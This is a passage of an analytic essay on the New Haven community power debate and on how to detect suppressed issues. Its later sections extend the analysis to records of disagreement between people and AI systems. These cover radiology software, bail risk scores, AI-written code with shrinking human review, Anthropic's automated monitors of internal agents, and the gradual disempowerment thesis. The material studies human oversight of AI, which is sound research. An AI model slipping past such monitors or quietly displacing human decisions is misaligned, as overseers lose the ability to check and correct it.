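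| Stage | Dahl's account | Domhoff's account |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving | Planners and the existing agency | Rotival and Orr, with the Chamber's support |
| Enabling | Lee and Logue, with help from Yale's offer | Yale as buyer, Bush in Washington, and changes in law |
| Deciding | Lee and Logue | Business leaders and planners, before Lee took office |
| Carrying out | Lee and Logue | Lee and Logue |

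If each stage counts as one possible success, Lee and Logue have three out of four in Dahl's account and one out of four in Domhoff's. The two accounts differ mainly on the second and third stages.

The documents support Domhoff on who enabled redevelopment, although Lee and Logue deserve part of the credit. Yale's commitment was necessary for the application, and Bush's help was useful. The highway also mattered. When the state commissioner first agreed to build the connector, Lee and Logue said it was too short and reopened the negotiations. Business leaders and lawyers also lobbied the legislature for the connector.

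Dahl has the better case on who decided. The Chamber could not apply for a grant or take anyone's property, and its leaders met Lee in 1953 to urge him to get action started. They would not have needed to do so if they had already decided the matter. Others had settled the plan's main features, but Lee's government adopted it. Lee and Logue should therefore get credit for two stages and a share of a third.

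### Early support as evidence of power

A group can want something long before it happens without having caused it. This is a particular problem for Domhoff, who believes growth coalitions are powerful in most American cities. If nearly every city had bankers and merchants who wanted a new downtown, their wishes cannot explain why New Haven received more than twice as much per resident as any other city, so he needs Yale and Bush to explain the difference.

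To judge Lee's contribution, we can ask what would have happened if he had lost in 1953. Domhoff found that the Republican mayor, Celentano, talked about renewal plans more than Lee did during the campaign. A re-elected Celentano would have had the same plan, new law and likely buyer, as well as a senator from his own party. Oak Street would probably have gone ahead in some form. Church Street is much less certain, because it was a larger gamble and needed years of bargaining with owners, developers and federal officials.

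Domhoff's own account supports this distinction. He writes that the business leaders could not bring landowners and shopkeepers together, and that most of them ended up with little part in the work while Lee, his aides and Bush coordinated with Washington. Dahl said that the Economic Notables could neither agree on a programme nor put one through. The Chamber minutes are strong evidence that its leaders did agree on one, but Domhoff accepts that they could not have put it through alone.

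He is also selective about witnesses. He calls Lee and Logue self-serving when they claim credit but relies on them when they give it to someone else. This is defensible, because people seldom make up stories that diminish their own part. The same reasoning should have made him more cautious about Chamber leaders who told Dahl that the programme was theirs.

The archives are selective too. The Chamber kept minutes and Yale kept files, but the tenants of Oak Street had neither. Stone and Whelan warn that much of local politics depends on tacit understandings that formal sources barely document. The missing evidence could concern business influence over Lee, but it could equally concern promises he made to unions or party leaders. A side's activity is easier to see when its archive is larger, and a reader should allow for this before comparing the amounts of evidence.

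### Replies from Dahl's side

Dahl reviewed *Who Really Rules?* in 1979. Domhoff's description of the review is hostile and focuses on the dispute over who belonged to the elite, which has no bearing on the minutes or the letters. Dahl's better answer is the measure of direct influence in *Who Governs?*, under which promising the mayor full cooperation over lunch does not count as a success.

Polsby published a second edition of *Community Power and Political Theory* in 1980. According to Domhoff, Polsby and other critics argue that a group may benefit from a policy without having brought it about, and that people in prominent positions may be figureheads. Domhoff calls such objections niggling, but the first is serious here because he places great weight on the land that Yale and business received. They could have received it from a mayor who wanted to rebuild the city for his own reasons.

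Wolfinger's book came out several years before Domhoff's and includes much of the same evidence. He reported the bidding rule that would have let the city choose Yale and the loan that led to Macy's. In his view, these were resources that a skilful mayor had learned to use. The facts fit this interpretation about as well as they fit Domhoff's.

Douglas Rae, a later Yale political scientist, returned to the subject in *City: Urbanism and Its End* (2003). According to Domhoff, Rae deplored what renewal had done to poor residents but still held that Dahl had analysed the process correctly. Shelterforce's review of the book, *the rebirth of urbanism* (2005), quotes him calling Lee's staff "the smartest and most arrogant people who had ever served" in running so modest a city. Rae's support for Dahl carries some weight because he had four decades of hindsight and no need to defend the results,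 though he also belonged to Yale, whose role in redevelopment was under dispute.

### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that Rotival had proposed clearing Oak Street before Lee became mayor and that the programme depended on federal money. They also agree that Lee and Logue ran the programme with great skill from 1955, that Lee had to sell it to voters and small businesses, and that the Citizens Action Commission initiated almost nothing. Dahl treated the commission's lack of initiative as a sign that the businessmen were weak, while Domhoff replies that everyone at the 1953 lunch understood that the commission was meant for publicity.

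Domhoff says that the bank and Yale "ruled" while Lee and Logue "governed," where ruling means setting the goals and limits within which officials work. Showing this would require an example of a project that Lee wanted but gave up because the bank or Yale objected. Domhoff found that Lee met a demand from the bank and resisted demands from the Chamber, but he found no large project that Lee dropped for this reason.

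## Looking for issues that never became decisions

If Mayor Lee had given up a large project because a bank objected, letters or drafts might still show it, but a complaint that nobody brought to city hall may have left no papers. In the 1960s Bachrach and Baratz argued that some of the power in any city lies in keeping such complaints out of politics, and that researchers cannot find them by reconstructing decisions. Dahl's allies replied that nobody can test a claim about decisions that never took place.

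### Why the conflict had to be visible

As Lukes reconstructs it, the New Haven group's rule requires researchers to study particular decisions over which people disagreed and to learn what people wanted from what they said and did. Polsby defended this by equating a person's interests with the policies he prefers. On this view, two bankers who disagree about a tax have conflicting interests, while a banker and a tenant who agree about it do not. Dahl added that a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a significant part of the "political stratum," the minority of residents who are heavily involved in politics.

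The rule keeps claims about power open to refutation. Suppose a researcher says that a bank rules a city, then learns that tenants supported the bank's plan to clear their street. Without the rule, he could say the bank had deceived them about their real interests. If they had opposed the plan and lost, he would have called that a victory for the bank, so neither response could have been evidence against his claim. Polsby complained that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him.

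But the rule also excludes true claims of this kind. If the bank really had misled the tenants, a researcher following the rule would record that everyone agreed.

### Grievances that people kept to themselves

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz wrote that a nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from a case in which a council hears a demand and decides to do nothing, which Dahl's method could record as a veto.

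Their example comes from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had grievances but kept quiet, so nobody had to veto anything. The administrators knew that the town's leaders held rural values and were mostly not professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

Wolfinger drew a different lesson from the same book. Expected reactions had silenced the administrators, but they also led the village board to act. Springdale's Community Club regularly pressed the board for action, and the board gave way when a measure had enough support, because its members feared that the club's allies would run candidates against them.

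Bachrach and Baratz also argued that researchers could not tell which issues were important until they had studied the values and rules that protected a city's leaders. Frey (1971), in *Comment*, quotes their standard, under which an issue is important if it challenges the predominant values or the established "rules of the game," and unimportant otherwise. This would change the New Haven list drastically. Lee's redevelopment programme might not qualify, since it rebuilt downtown with the support of the city's leading institutions, but Lebov's metal houses probably would, since they challenged segregation. The standard is too narrow, because a programme that displaced a fifth of the population is important whether or not it challenged anyone's values. But it helps identify demands that Dahl's team was likely to overlook.

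The best candidate for a suppressed issue in New Haven is the treatment of Black residents in housing and schools. Dahl believed that all the major groups in the city shared one system of beliefs. Stone and Whelan reply that he left this assumption largely untested, and that the racial conflict of the 1960s contradicted it. Disputes over school busing and integrated housing reached a crisis in New Haven within a few years of the fieldwork.

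Two explanations fit that timing. Black residents may have had these grievances in the 1950s and found no way to press them, or the civil rights movement may have raised their expectations later. Only the first would be a nondecision as Bachrach and Baratz defined it. They told researchers to look for grievances, including *covert* ones that had never entered the political system, among people who seemed disadvantaged.

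Dahl's own data could help, because his team's 1959 survey asked voters about local problems. If one in eight of the 525 respondents were Black, there would be about 65 of them, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for their answers. Even with that wide margin, if half of them named segregated housing or schools, the grievance clearly came before the public dispute. A low figure would be harder to interpret, because the sample covered only registered voters.

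The tenants of Oak Street are a weaker case because there is so little evidence of what they wanted. They may have been unhappy about losing their homes, or glad to leave terrible housing, or both. Federal law required a public hearing before a city bought land for renewal, so a researcher could begin by checking whether any tenants spoke at the Oak Street hearing.

### Wants that fit the existing order

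Bachrach and Baratz kept one part of the rule they were attacking, the requirement that power involve a conflict of interests or values. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The man stops, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped for an unarmed sentry, so Bachrach and Baratz concluded that the sentry had exercised no power over him.

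Lukes's objection applies here. The sentry may have had no power over the soldier, but the army did, because it trained him to want to obey. In Lukes's view, A can exercise power over B by making him act against his wishes or by shaping those wishes. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe God ordained it. They then have no grievance for a researcher to find. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power, after open decisions and control of the agenda. There is still a latent conflict between what the powerful want and the "real interests" of people who may be unaware of those interests.

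Bachrach and Baratz had written that when everyone seems to accept the status quo, nobody can tell empirically whether the consensus is genuine, and that the question was perhaps one for a philosopher. They later moved closer to Lukes's position. *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) argues that in a reasonably stable political system, the people who shape its norms, myths and institutions exercise most of the power, not those who make decisions or set agendas.

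Dahl had already conceded much of this. He wrote that leaders "also shape preferences," and that the patricians of early New Haven and the people they governed both believed patrician rule was legitimate. He also thought the schools had subjected almost every adult to "some degree of indoctrination."

His defence, that competing leaders offset one another's persuasion, is weakest for redevelopment, because Mayor Lee, leading bankers, labour leaders and Yale all supported it. Lee's publicity may therefore have produced some of the support he saw in his election victories. But the publicity did not save the new city charter or stop the Church Street merchants from suing.

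It is harder to settle whether the programme misled people about their interests. Suppose a tenant supported the clearance because officials promised him a better flat, and the city then had none to offer. A researcher could ask people like him about the clearance before and after they moved. If most changed their minds when they learned the facts, their earlier support is poor evidence of what they wanted. But a tenant might want a sound roof, a low rent and neighbours he knew, and clearance might give him only the first. Lukes later admitted that his original argument wrongly assumed people have unitary interests. A claim that someone acted against his interests therefore has to specify which ones.

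Lukes also discusses James Scott's objection that power of this kind is extremely rare or nonexistent because dominated people always resist, openly or covertly. If Scott is right, a thorough search for hidden grievances would be enough, and nobody would need to make claims about real interests.

### The replies from Merelman and Wolfinger

Richard Merelman, another political scientist, answered Bachrach and Baratz in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968). He thought the idea of a false consensus could escape refutation, as Dahl had found with theories of a hidden elite, because its supporters could treat agreement as evidence of successful control. Merelman appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific theory must be open to refutation.

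He also doubted that a group could keep issues off the agenda for long. Leaders specialize and then quarrel, and he noted that even Springdale's small, homogeneous elite could not always agree. He thought political activists tend to have convictions too strong for them to avoid decisions forever. He held that if people keep quiet because they fear a powerful group, past and present demonstrations of its power are the best guide to what they expect. On this view, someone must have seen the group win a fight that a researcher can reconstruct.

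The last argument is the most useful, because it shows critics what to look for, but a fight may have taken place long before the period of the study. The other arguments show only that silence is unlikely to be permanent, and people can lose a great deal when a demand comes thirteen years late.

Wolfinger blamed the lack of research on nondecisions partly on the concept's unrealistic assumptions. Studying nondecisions also required data that were hard or impossible to get, and he thought that even the available data could not support sensible conclusions about who had power. He was especially critical of the definition in Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, which describes a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. As Wolfinger read it, this definition means that a decision-maker makes a nondecision every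 time he wins.

The book's examples from Baltimore support his complaint. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also included the leading business association's support for racial integration, arguing that it weakened militant Black groups by dividing them from middle-class ones. A concept that covers all of these can't help a researcher decide who has power. They also surveyed Baltimore residents but, Wolfinger pointed out, hardly used the results.

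It is also not always obvious whom a rule favours. In work with Fred Greenstein on the referendum that repealed California's fair housing law, Wolfinger observed that procedures that let more people take part can also help preserve inequality. A researcher who assumes that closed procedures protect the privileged and open ones help everyone else may therefore misjudge whom a rule favours.

People may also have ordinary reasons for staying quiet. Wolfinger cited the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that joining a collective effort may not be worthwhile for any individual member. If a successful protest would be worth $200 to a tenant, and joining would raise its chance of success by one in a thousand, then joining is worth 20 cents to him. He might stay home even if nobody had frightened or misled him.

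### Frey's two steps

Frederick Frey had refereed Wolfinger's article and described himself as a noncombatant in the dispute. He agreed that Bachrach and Baratz's procedures were unsatisfactory, but thought researchers could study non-issues by first establishing why one would expect people to try to influence a decision, and then finding what prevented them from trying.

The expectation can come from theory or from comparison. Andrew McFarland, whom Frey cites, suggested that observers either state their assumptions about human behaviour openly or look at what happens in other places. For example, if tenants in nine cities with bad housing organized and tenants in a tenth did not, the tenth needs an explanation. Landlords might have threatened the tenants there, or a new housing programme might have met their demands.

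This answers the charge that claims of suppression are untestable, because such a claim can fail at either step. If tenants elsewhere also kept quiet, there was no reason to expect a protest here. If tenants elsewhere did protest, but nothing stopped the tenants here from doing the same, there was no suppression.

However, comparing cities is not enough to show that someone kept an issue off the agenda. Many cities of New Haven's size had no renewal project under way in 1963, so renewal would count as a missing issue in all of them. Someone may have kept it off the agenda in some of these cities, but others may have had no use for it.

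In his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* (1971), Wolfinger thanked Frey for taking the idea of nondecisions out of its ideological setting. He agreed that researchers could study policy issue by issue without worrying about criteria for selecting the issues, and that they miss many exercises of power if they look only at open conflict. He added that he knew of nobody who had denied this last point, and that Dahl had counted unopposed proposals as well as contested ones.

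That reply only partly meets the criticism, because the record includes unopposed proposals that the city adopted but not demands that nobody made. Studying policy issue by issue lets Dahl's side avoid the problem of choosing a fair sample, but without one, the results also can't support a general conclusion about who governed New Haven.

### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* came out in the same year as Wolfinger's article and supplied the kind of research Wolfinger had found missing. Crenson started from the modest assumption that most people would rather not breathe dirty air, and asked why some polluted cities had acted much sooner than others. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and pollution, but East Chicago passed an ordinance to control the pollution in 1949 and Gary did not do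 so until 1962.

Crenson found two main differences between Gary and East Chicago. U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago's economy depended on several companies. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance.

U.S. Steel never campaigned openly against pollution control in Gary. One local campaigner recalled that its executives agreed the pollution was terrible but did nothing for or against controls, and he wished there had been a fight. In Crenson's account, the company's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the city's agenda for years. When Gary did act, partly because it expected state or federal intervention, the officials who drafted the ordinance took account of what they thought the company would accept. A tally of initiations and vetoes would have credited U.S. Steel with no influence.

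Crenson could not separate the effect of a dominant company from that of a strong party by comparing two cities, so he also used interviews with local leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally had a similar effect, which he explained by their preference for benefits they could give to particular supporters, such as jobs, over benefits that go to everyone, such as clean air.

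The New Haven group had criticized Hunter for treating a reputation for power as power itself. That objection applies less to Crenson, who was testing whether such a reputation discouraged people from raising an issue.

A more serious criticism is that Gary's residents may have known about the pollution and put their jobs first. East Chicago also depended on steel and still passed an ordinance, which weakens this criticism. But losing one of several companies would have hurt East Chicago less than losing U.S. Steel would have hurt Gary. To settle this, a researcher would need to know what residents wanted at the time and whether U.S. Steel would have cut jobs in response to an ordinance. If residents wrongly believed that it would, the company gained from their false belief. If they were right, their silence was a reasonable choice between two bad options, but U.S. Steel had the power to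 impose that choice on them.

The case also tests Merelman's view that fear depends on demonstrations of power. U.S. Steel had defeated a major strike in Gary in 1919, which may have helped build its reputation, but a study of city decisions in the 1950s would not have found the strike.

### Quiet and protest in an Appalachian valley

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa asked why people in the Clear Fork Valley, on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky, so seldom challenged the company that owned most of their land. The American Association, a British-owned firm, had arrived in the late 1880s. The valley was rich in coal, but its people were poor, and the company paid little in local taxes.

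Gaventa, whom Lukes had taught at Oxford, wanted to know whether this quiet amounted to consent. He used three kinds of evidence:

- the history of the quiet, to see whether it had followed defeats or threats
- the ways in which people got their information and their ideas about what was possible
- what people did when the company's hold weakened or new opportunities appeared

Miners in the area rebelled in the early 1930s, and employers and local authorities put the rebellion down, often violently. Gaventa argued that repeated defeats lead people to stop trying, and that after long enough they may also stop believing they could change their situation. In the 1970s, when community groups and outside help gave residents new ways to act, some began to challenge the company over land, taxes and strip mining.

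This supports part of each side's argument. Merelman was right that fear had a visible origin, since the strikes were open conflicts that a researcher could reconstruct. But they had happened about forty years earlier, so if Gaventa had applied Dahl's method to a single recent decade, he would have found few disputes and might have concluded that people were content.

The later protests are harder to interpret. They may have expressed complaints that residents had held for decades, or outside organizers may have brought the ideas with them. Gaventa had worked with community groups in the valley, which gave him unusual access but also a stake in the answer. Letters, songs or union minutes from before the organizers came that contained the same complaints would be good evidence that the grievances were the residents' own.

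### Evidence of a suppressed issue

These studies suggest a set of questions that can count for or against a claim of suppression.

| Question | Supports suppression | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did people have the grievance at the time? | Dated complaints, survey answers or private letters | They first mention it years later, after conditions changed |
| Was there reason to expect them to press it? | People in similar places did | People in similar places also stayed quiet |
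| What stopped them? | A particular rule, threat, past punishment or refusal to hear them | Others with similar complaints used the same channels successfully |
| What happened when the obstacle weakened? | The demand soon appeared | Nothing changed |
| Who gained from the silence? | Those behind the obstacle kept something the demand threatened | The demand would have cost them nothing |

The case needs both a grievance and an obstacle, because an unhappy person may stay quiet for many reasons and an obstacle matters only if it stops someone. The other answers strengthen the case. Silence that benefits a company is weak evidence by itself, since companies benefit from many things they did not cause.

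Lukes's cases need a different first question, because the people in them have no grievance to report. The researcher has to ask what they want once they learn something that others had kept from them, or once they see a real alternative. If workers approve of a factory's dust until they read a medical report that the owner had hidden, and then demand a filter, their demand supports the claim that he shaped their wants. If they still approve after reading it, the claim is weaker.

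In New Haven, segregated housing has a good chance of passing these tests. The veto of Lebov's houses was a visible obstacle, and demands for integration followed within a few years. The record lacks dated evidence of what the people who would have lived in those houses wanted, and of whether Lebov's defeat discouraged anyone else from trying.

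## Existing records of disagreement between people and AI systems

Dahl's team often had to ask people, years after the event, what they had wanted. When a person and an AI system judge the same case, a computer can record what the system recommended and when. To establish who prevailed, a researcher also needs the person's first position, the outcome they considered correct before seeing the recommendation. Without it, someone who agreed with the system all along looks the same as someone who gave way to it.

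Many studies compare how accurate people and AI systems are, which is a separate question from how disagreements between them are resolved. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judges, describes a simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm's bail decisions could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7 per cent. The judges in the data never saw the algorithm's advice, so the result cannot show whether they would have followed it.

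### Breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 screening sites where radiologists could choose, case by case, whether to use an AI system. Vara, the company that makes the system, employed at least one author. For each of 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used the system. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert asked the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist could then keep the original judgment or accept the software's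 rating.

The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, or 48 per cent, and the conferences recalled 541 of those women. So at least 24 per cent of these disagreements ended as the software had suggested, about half the rate at which individual radiologists accepted the alert. The radiologists' first judgements were not fully independent of the software, because it also tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in their worklist, so a missing tag already hinted at its assessment.

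The tags also show how easily a researcher could overestimate deference to the software. Readers sent 8,032 examinations to a conference although the software had tagged them normal, and the conferences dismissed 76 per cent of these suspicions. In the control group, where the radiologists could not see the tags, conferences dismissed 79 per cent of the suspicions about examinations that the software rated the same way. Most of the agreement between the conferences and the software was therefore probably what Barry called luck, since the conferences would have reached the same result without the software. The comparison is imperfect because radiologists chose when to use the software.

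Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, separated the radiologists' judgments from the software's more strictly. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the software's ratings. The software's highest risk score sent a case to the conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The conference members, including the two radiologists, could see the software's rating when they decided. Subtracting the study's published totals from one another gives the following results.

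| Who flagged the case | Cases at the conference | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 |
| At least one radiologist, but not the software | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 |
| Software only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |

The software and the radiologists differed in 1,902 of the 2,264 cases. The panel recalled the woman 17 per cent of the time when only the software flagged a case, and 40 per cent of the time when only radiologists did. Accuracy does not seem to explain the panel's preference for its own members' suspicions, since about 1.2 per cent of the cases in each group led to a cancer diagnosis. However, the table can't include cancers in women whom the panel did not recall. The nine invasive cancers that only the software found were all of a lower-risk type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive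 type.

The software raised the number of cancers found in this study by 9.5 per cent, even though the panel rejected most of the cases that only the software had flagged. An AI system can therefore improve results even if people overrule it in most disagreements.

### Judges and risk scores

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to commit another offence or miss a court date. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a randomized trial of one such score, the Public Safety Assessment, in four Utah counties. The score is a formula based on age and eight facts about criminal history, so it is much simpler than the software in the screening studies. Local rules turn the score into a recommendation for or against release without cash bail.

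The trial covered 9,855 cases. Judges saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the cases. They decided every case from written files, without a hearing, and did not record a view before looking at the recommendation. The table gives each combination as a share of all cases in its group. The last row was calculated by subtraction.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge saw the score | Judge did not see the score |
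|---|---|---|
| Score for release, judge released | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| Score for release, judge set bail | 46.1% | 52.7% |
| Score against release, judge released | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Score against release, judge set bail | 30.3% | 29.0% |

Judges who saw the score's recommendation departed from it in about 52 per cent of cases, and they prevailed every time because the decision was theirs. Judges who did not see it differed from it in about 58 per cent of cases, so showing it probably changed at least six decisions in every hundred. A researcher who counted only overrides would wrongly conclude that the score had no influence.

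The trial also comes close to measuring M, the difference between two probabilities that Dahl used to define power in 1957. Randomization creates two similar groups of decisions, which gives the comparison he lacked. When the recommendation was for release, judges released 28 per cent of defendants if they saw it and 20 per cent if they did not, so M = 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08. When it was against release, they set bail in 84 per cent of cases with the score and 85 per cent without it, so M is about −0.01. The score made judges slightly more lenient and hardly ever harsher.

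*Man and machine* reports that in the first field trial of the same assessment, with 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. That rate is evidence of influence only if it is higher than the rate of agreement without the advice, and the Utah judges' decisions matched 42 per cent of the recommendations they never saw.

The survey found no sign that judges relied too heavily on such scores. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations had less effect over time. They also found that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations would predict, so the fact that a person overrode a recommendation doesn't show that the person was right.

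Laboratory studies can record a participant's prediction, show them the algorithm's advice and record their prediction again. In one such study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases. If the total includes cases where the advice matched the first prediction, the rate was higher among actual disagreements.

### Approving code

Programmers propose changes to software in pull requests, which reviewers can comment on, approve or reject. The team merges accepted changes into the product and can revert them later if something goes wrong. When an AI system writes the code, its role is like that of Dahl's initiators, and the reviewer can veto its proposal. Reviewers see the code before they form an opinion, so these records contain no first positions.

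*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, a change described in the paper as essentially flat, and the share of reverts did not rise.

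These steady rates might suggest that people were as happy with the AI's code as they had been with their colleagues' code. But they were checking much less of it:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.
- The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.
- The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.
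- Each human reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

By the end, no human reviewer had taken a position on nearly a third of the pull requests. In those cases, the AI's proposal could lose a dispute only if its own author or an automated reviewer objected. Half of all pull requests received an approval without comment, and the records cannot show whether those reviewers had read the code carefully.

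The number of failed proposals also rose, which the merge rate alone does not show. If the two rates apply to the same months as the output figures, about 1.9 pull requests per developer went unmerged each month at the start (9 per cent of 21.2) and about 6.6 at the end (15 per cent of 44.3). Reviewers probably vetoed some of these, but authors may have withdrawn others. Researchers would have to count the two separately to know how often reviewers prevailed.

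He et al. treat the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but admit that it misses defects nobody has fixed. The rate is weaker evidence about power, because people can object only to problems they notice.

Other records also show limited review, although they differ on how readily people accept AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations up to June 2026. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests written without AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that used AI, and it fell below 30 per cent for a group labelled "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many AI agents at once. AI can't explain the whole gap, because people reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before such agents were in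 use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI system in open-source projects received no explicit review before people closed them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but commented more on those from four of the five agents it studied. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI-written requests are merged less often than human ones. Its own analysis of 40,214 pull requests found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a request succeeded. If reviewers respond largely to who submitted a request, a high acceptance rate may reflect trust in a colleague more than agreement with the AI.

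### What Anthropic's index measures

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI system, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. "Leads" refers to AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

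This index measures who does the work, and a supervisor may still make the final decision on all of it. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks and supervisors objected to the result in ten, the index would be 26 per cent whether the supervisors prevailed in all ten cases or in none.

The figure is also self-reported. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The new index uses work records, which avoids some of the problems of a survey, but someone still has to decide what counts as leading a task. Outsiders would need to see a sample of the records to check those decisions.

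Anthropic also released figures on its control of AI agents, which come closer to a record of disagreements. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before an agent could take it. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in a month. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

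The block rate measures how often one automated system stopped another, not how often people would have objected, because people see so few of the cases. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything objectionable or that the monitor missed most of the objectionable things they did. Checking a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed would help show which is true.

### Tracking the share of decisions made by AI

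*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Firms and states would hand over one task after another because AI did it better or more cheaply. To detect this, the paper proposes tracking measures such as "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems" and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

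Such a figure would help show how fast firms are delegating, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's index. Suppose AI systems choose 900 of the 1,000 suppliers at each of two companies. At the first, the managers are glad to be rid of the job and override the system whenever they care about a choice. At the second, the managers objected to 50 of the choices and lost every time. The share is 90 per cent at both companies, but only the second has a problem of the kind the paper describes. Kulveit and colleagues recognize the difficulty, listing the distinction between helpful assistance and the displacement of human influence as an open research question. Their measure would also need a rule for which decisions are "major", which Polsby's criteria failed to provide for city politics.

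Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario behind the proposal extrapolates current trends and depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that the scenario's feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Borrowing a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, he likens technology to an open door and says people can decide whether to go through it.

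The field records give some support to both sides. Virginia's judges gave less attention to recommendations over time, a small example of the resistance Jedlička expects. At the software company, reviewers who could not keep up let automated review take over much of their work within months, as the theory of gradual disempowerment would predict. Override records covering a longer period could help settle the argument. If people were pushing back, one would expect overrides to become more frequent, or at least more successful, as AI systems took on more decisions.

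However, such records would miss part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. They think institutions serve people largely because they depend on human labour, so a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might neglect them without overruling any particular person.

### The European Union's record-keeping rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require some organizations to keep part of the evidence that these studies had to collect for themselves. "High-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, welfare benefits and courts, must be able to log events automatically. The organizations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing these systems must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and must be aware of the danger of relying on it too much.

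These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding tools are generally outside the high-risk category, so the rules will not cover most of the code review described above.

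The Act does not generally require anyone to record a first position. Its most detailed logging rule, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, requires the log to name the people who verified a result, but not to record what they thought before they saw the match. An employer could therefore keep every log the Act requires and still not know how often its recruiters changed their minds about a candidate after seeing the system's ranking.

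## Drawing a sample of decisions to audit

To learn how often its staff prevail over an AI system, an institution has to collect first positions itself. Collecting them for every case would use up much of the time the system saves. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, so a sample may be all that anyone can check.

An office that handles its cases by computer can list its decisions and draw a random sample from the list, which no researcher could do in New Haven. The design below is a proposal that nobody appears to have carried out as a whole. Most of its parts come from financial auditing and from a long-running check on American unemployment benefits.

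### What a random draw repairs and what it loses

How researchers select issues can determine what they find. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) compares two earlier studies of American lobbying. One examined 80 issues that had received considerable press attention and found conflict between interest groups on all of them. The other examined 402 farm issues and found that 92 per cent affected only a particular product or stage of production, and that most groups tried to avoid conflict. Baumgartner and Leech attribute the contrast to how each study chose its issues.

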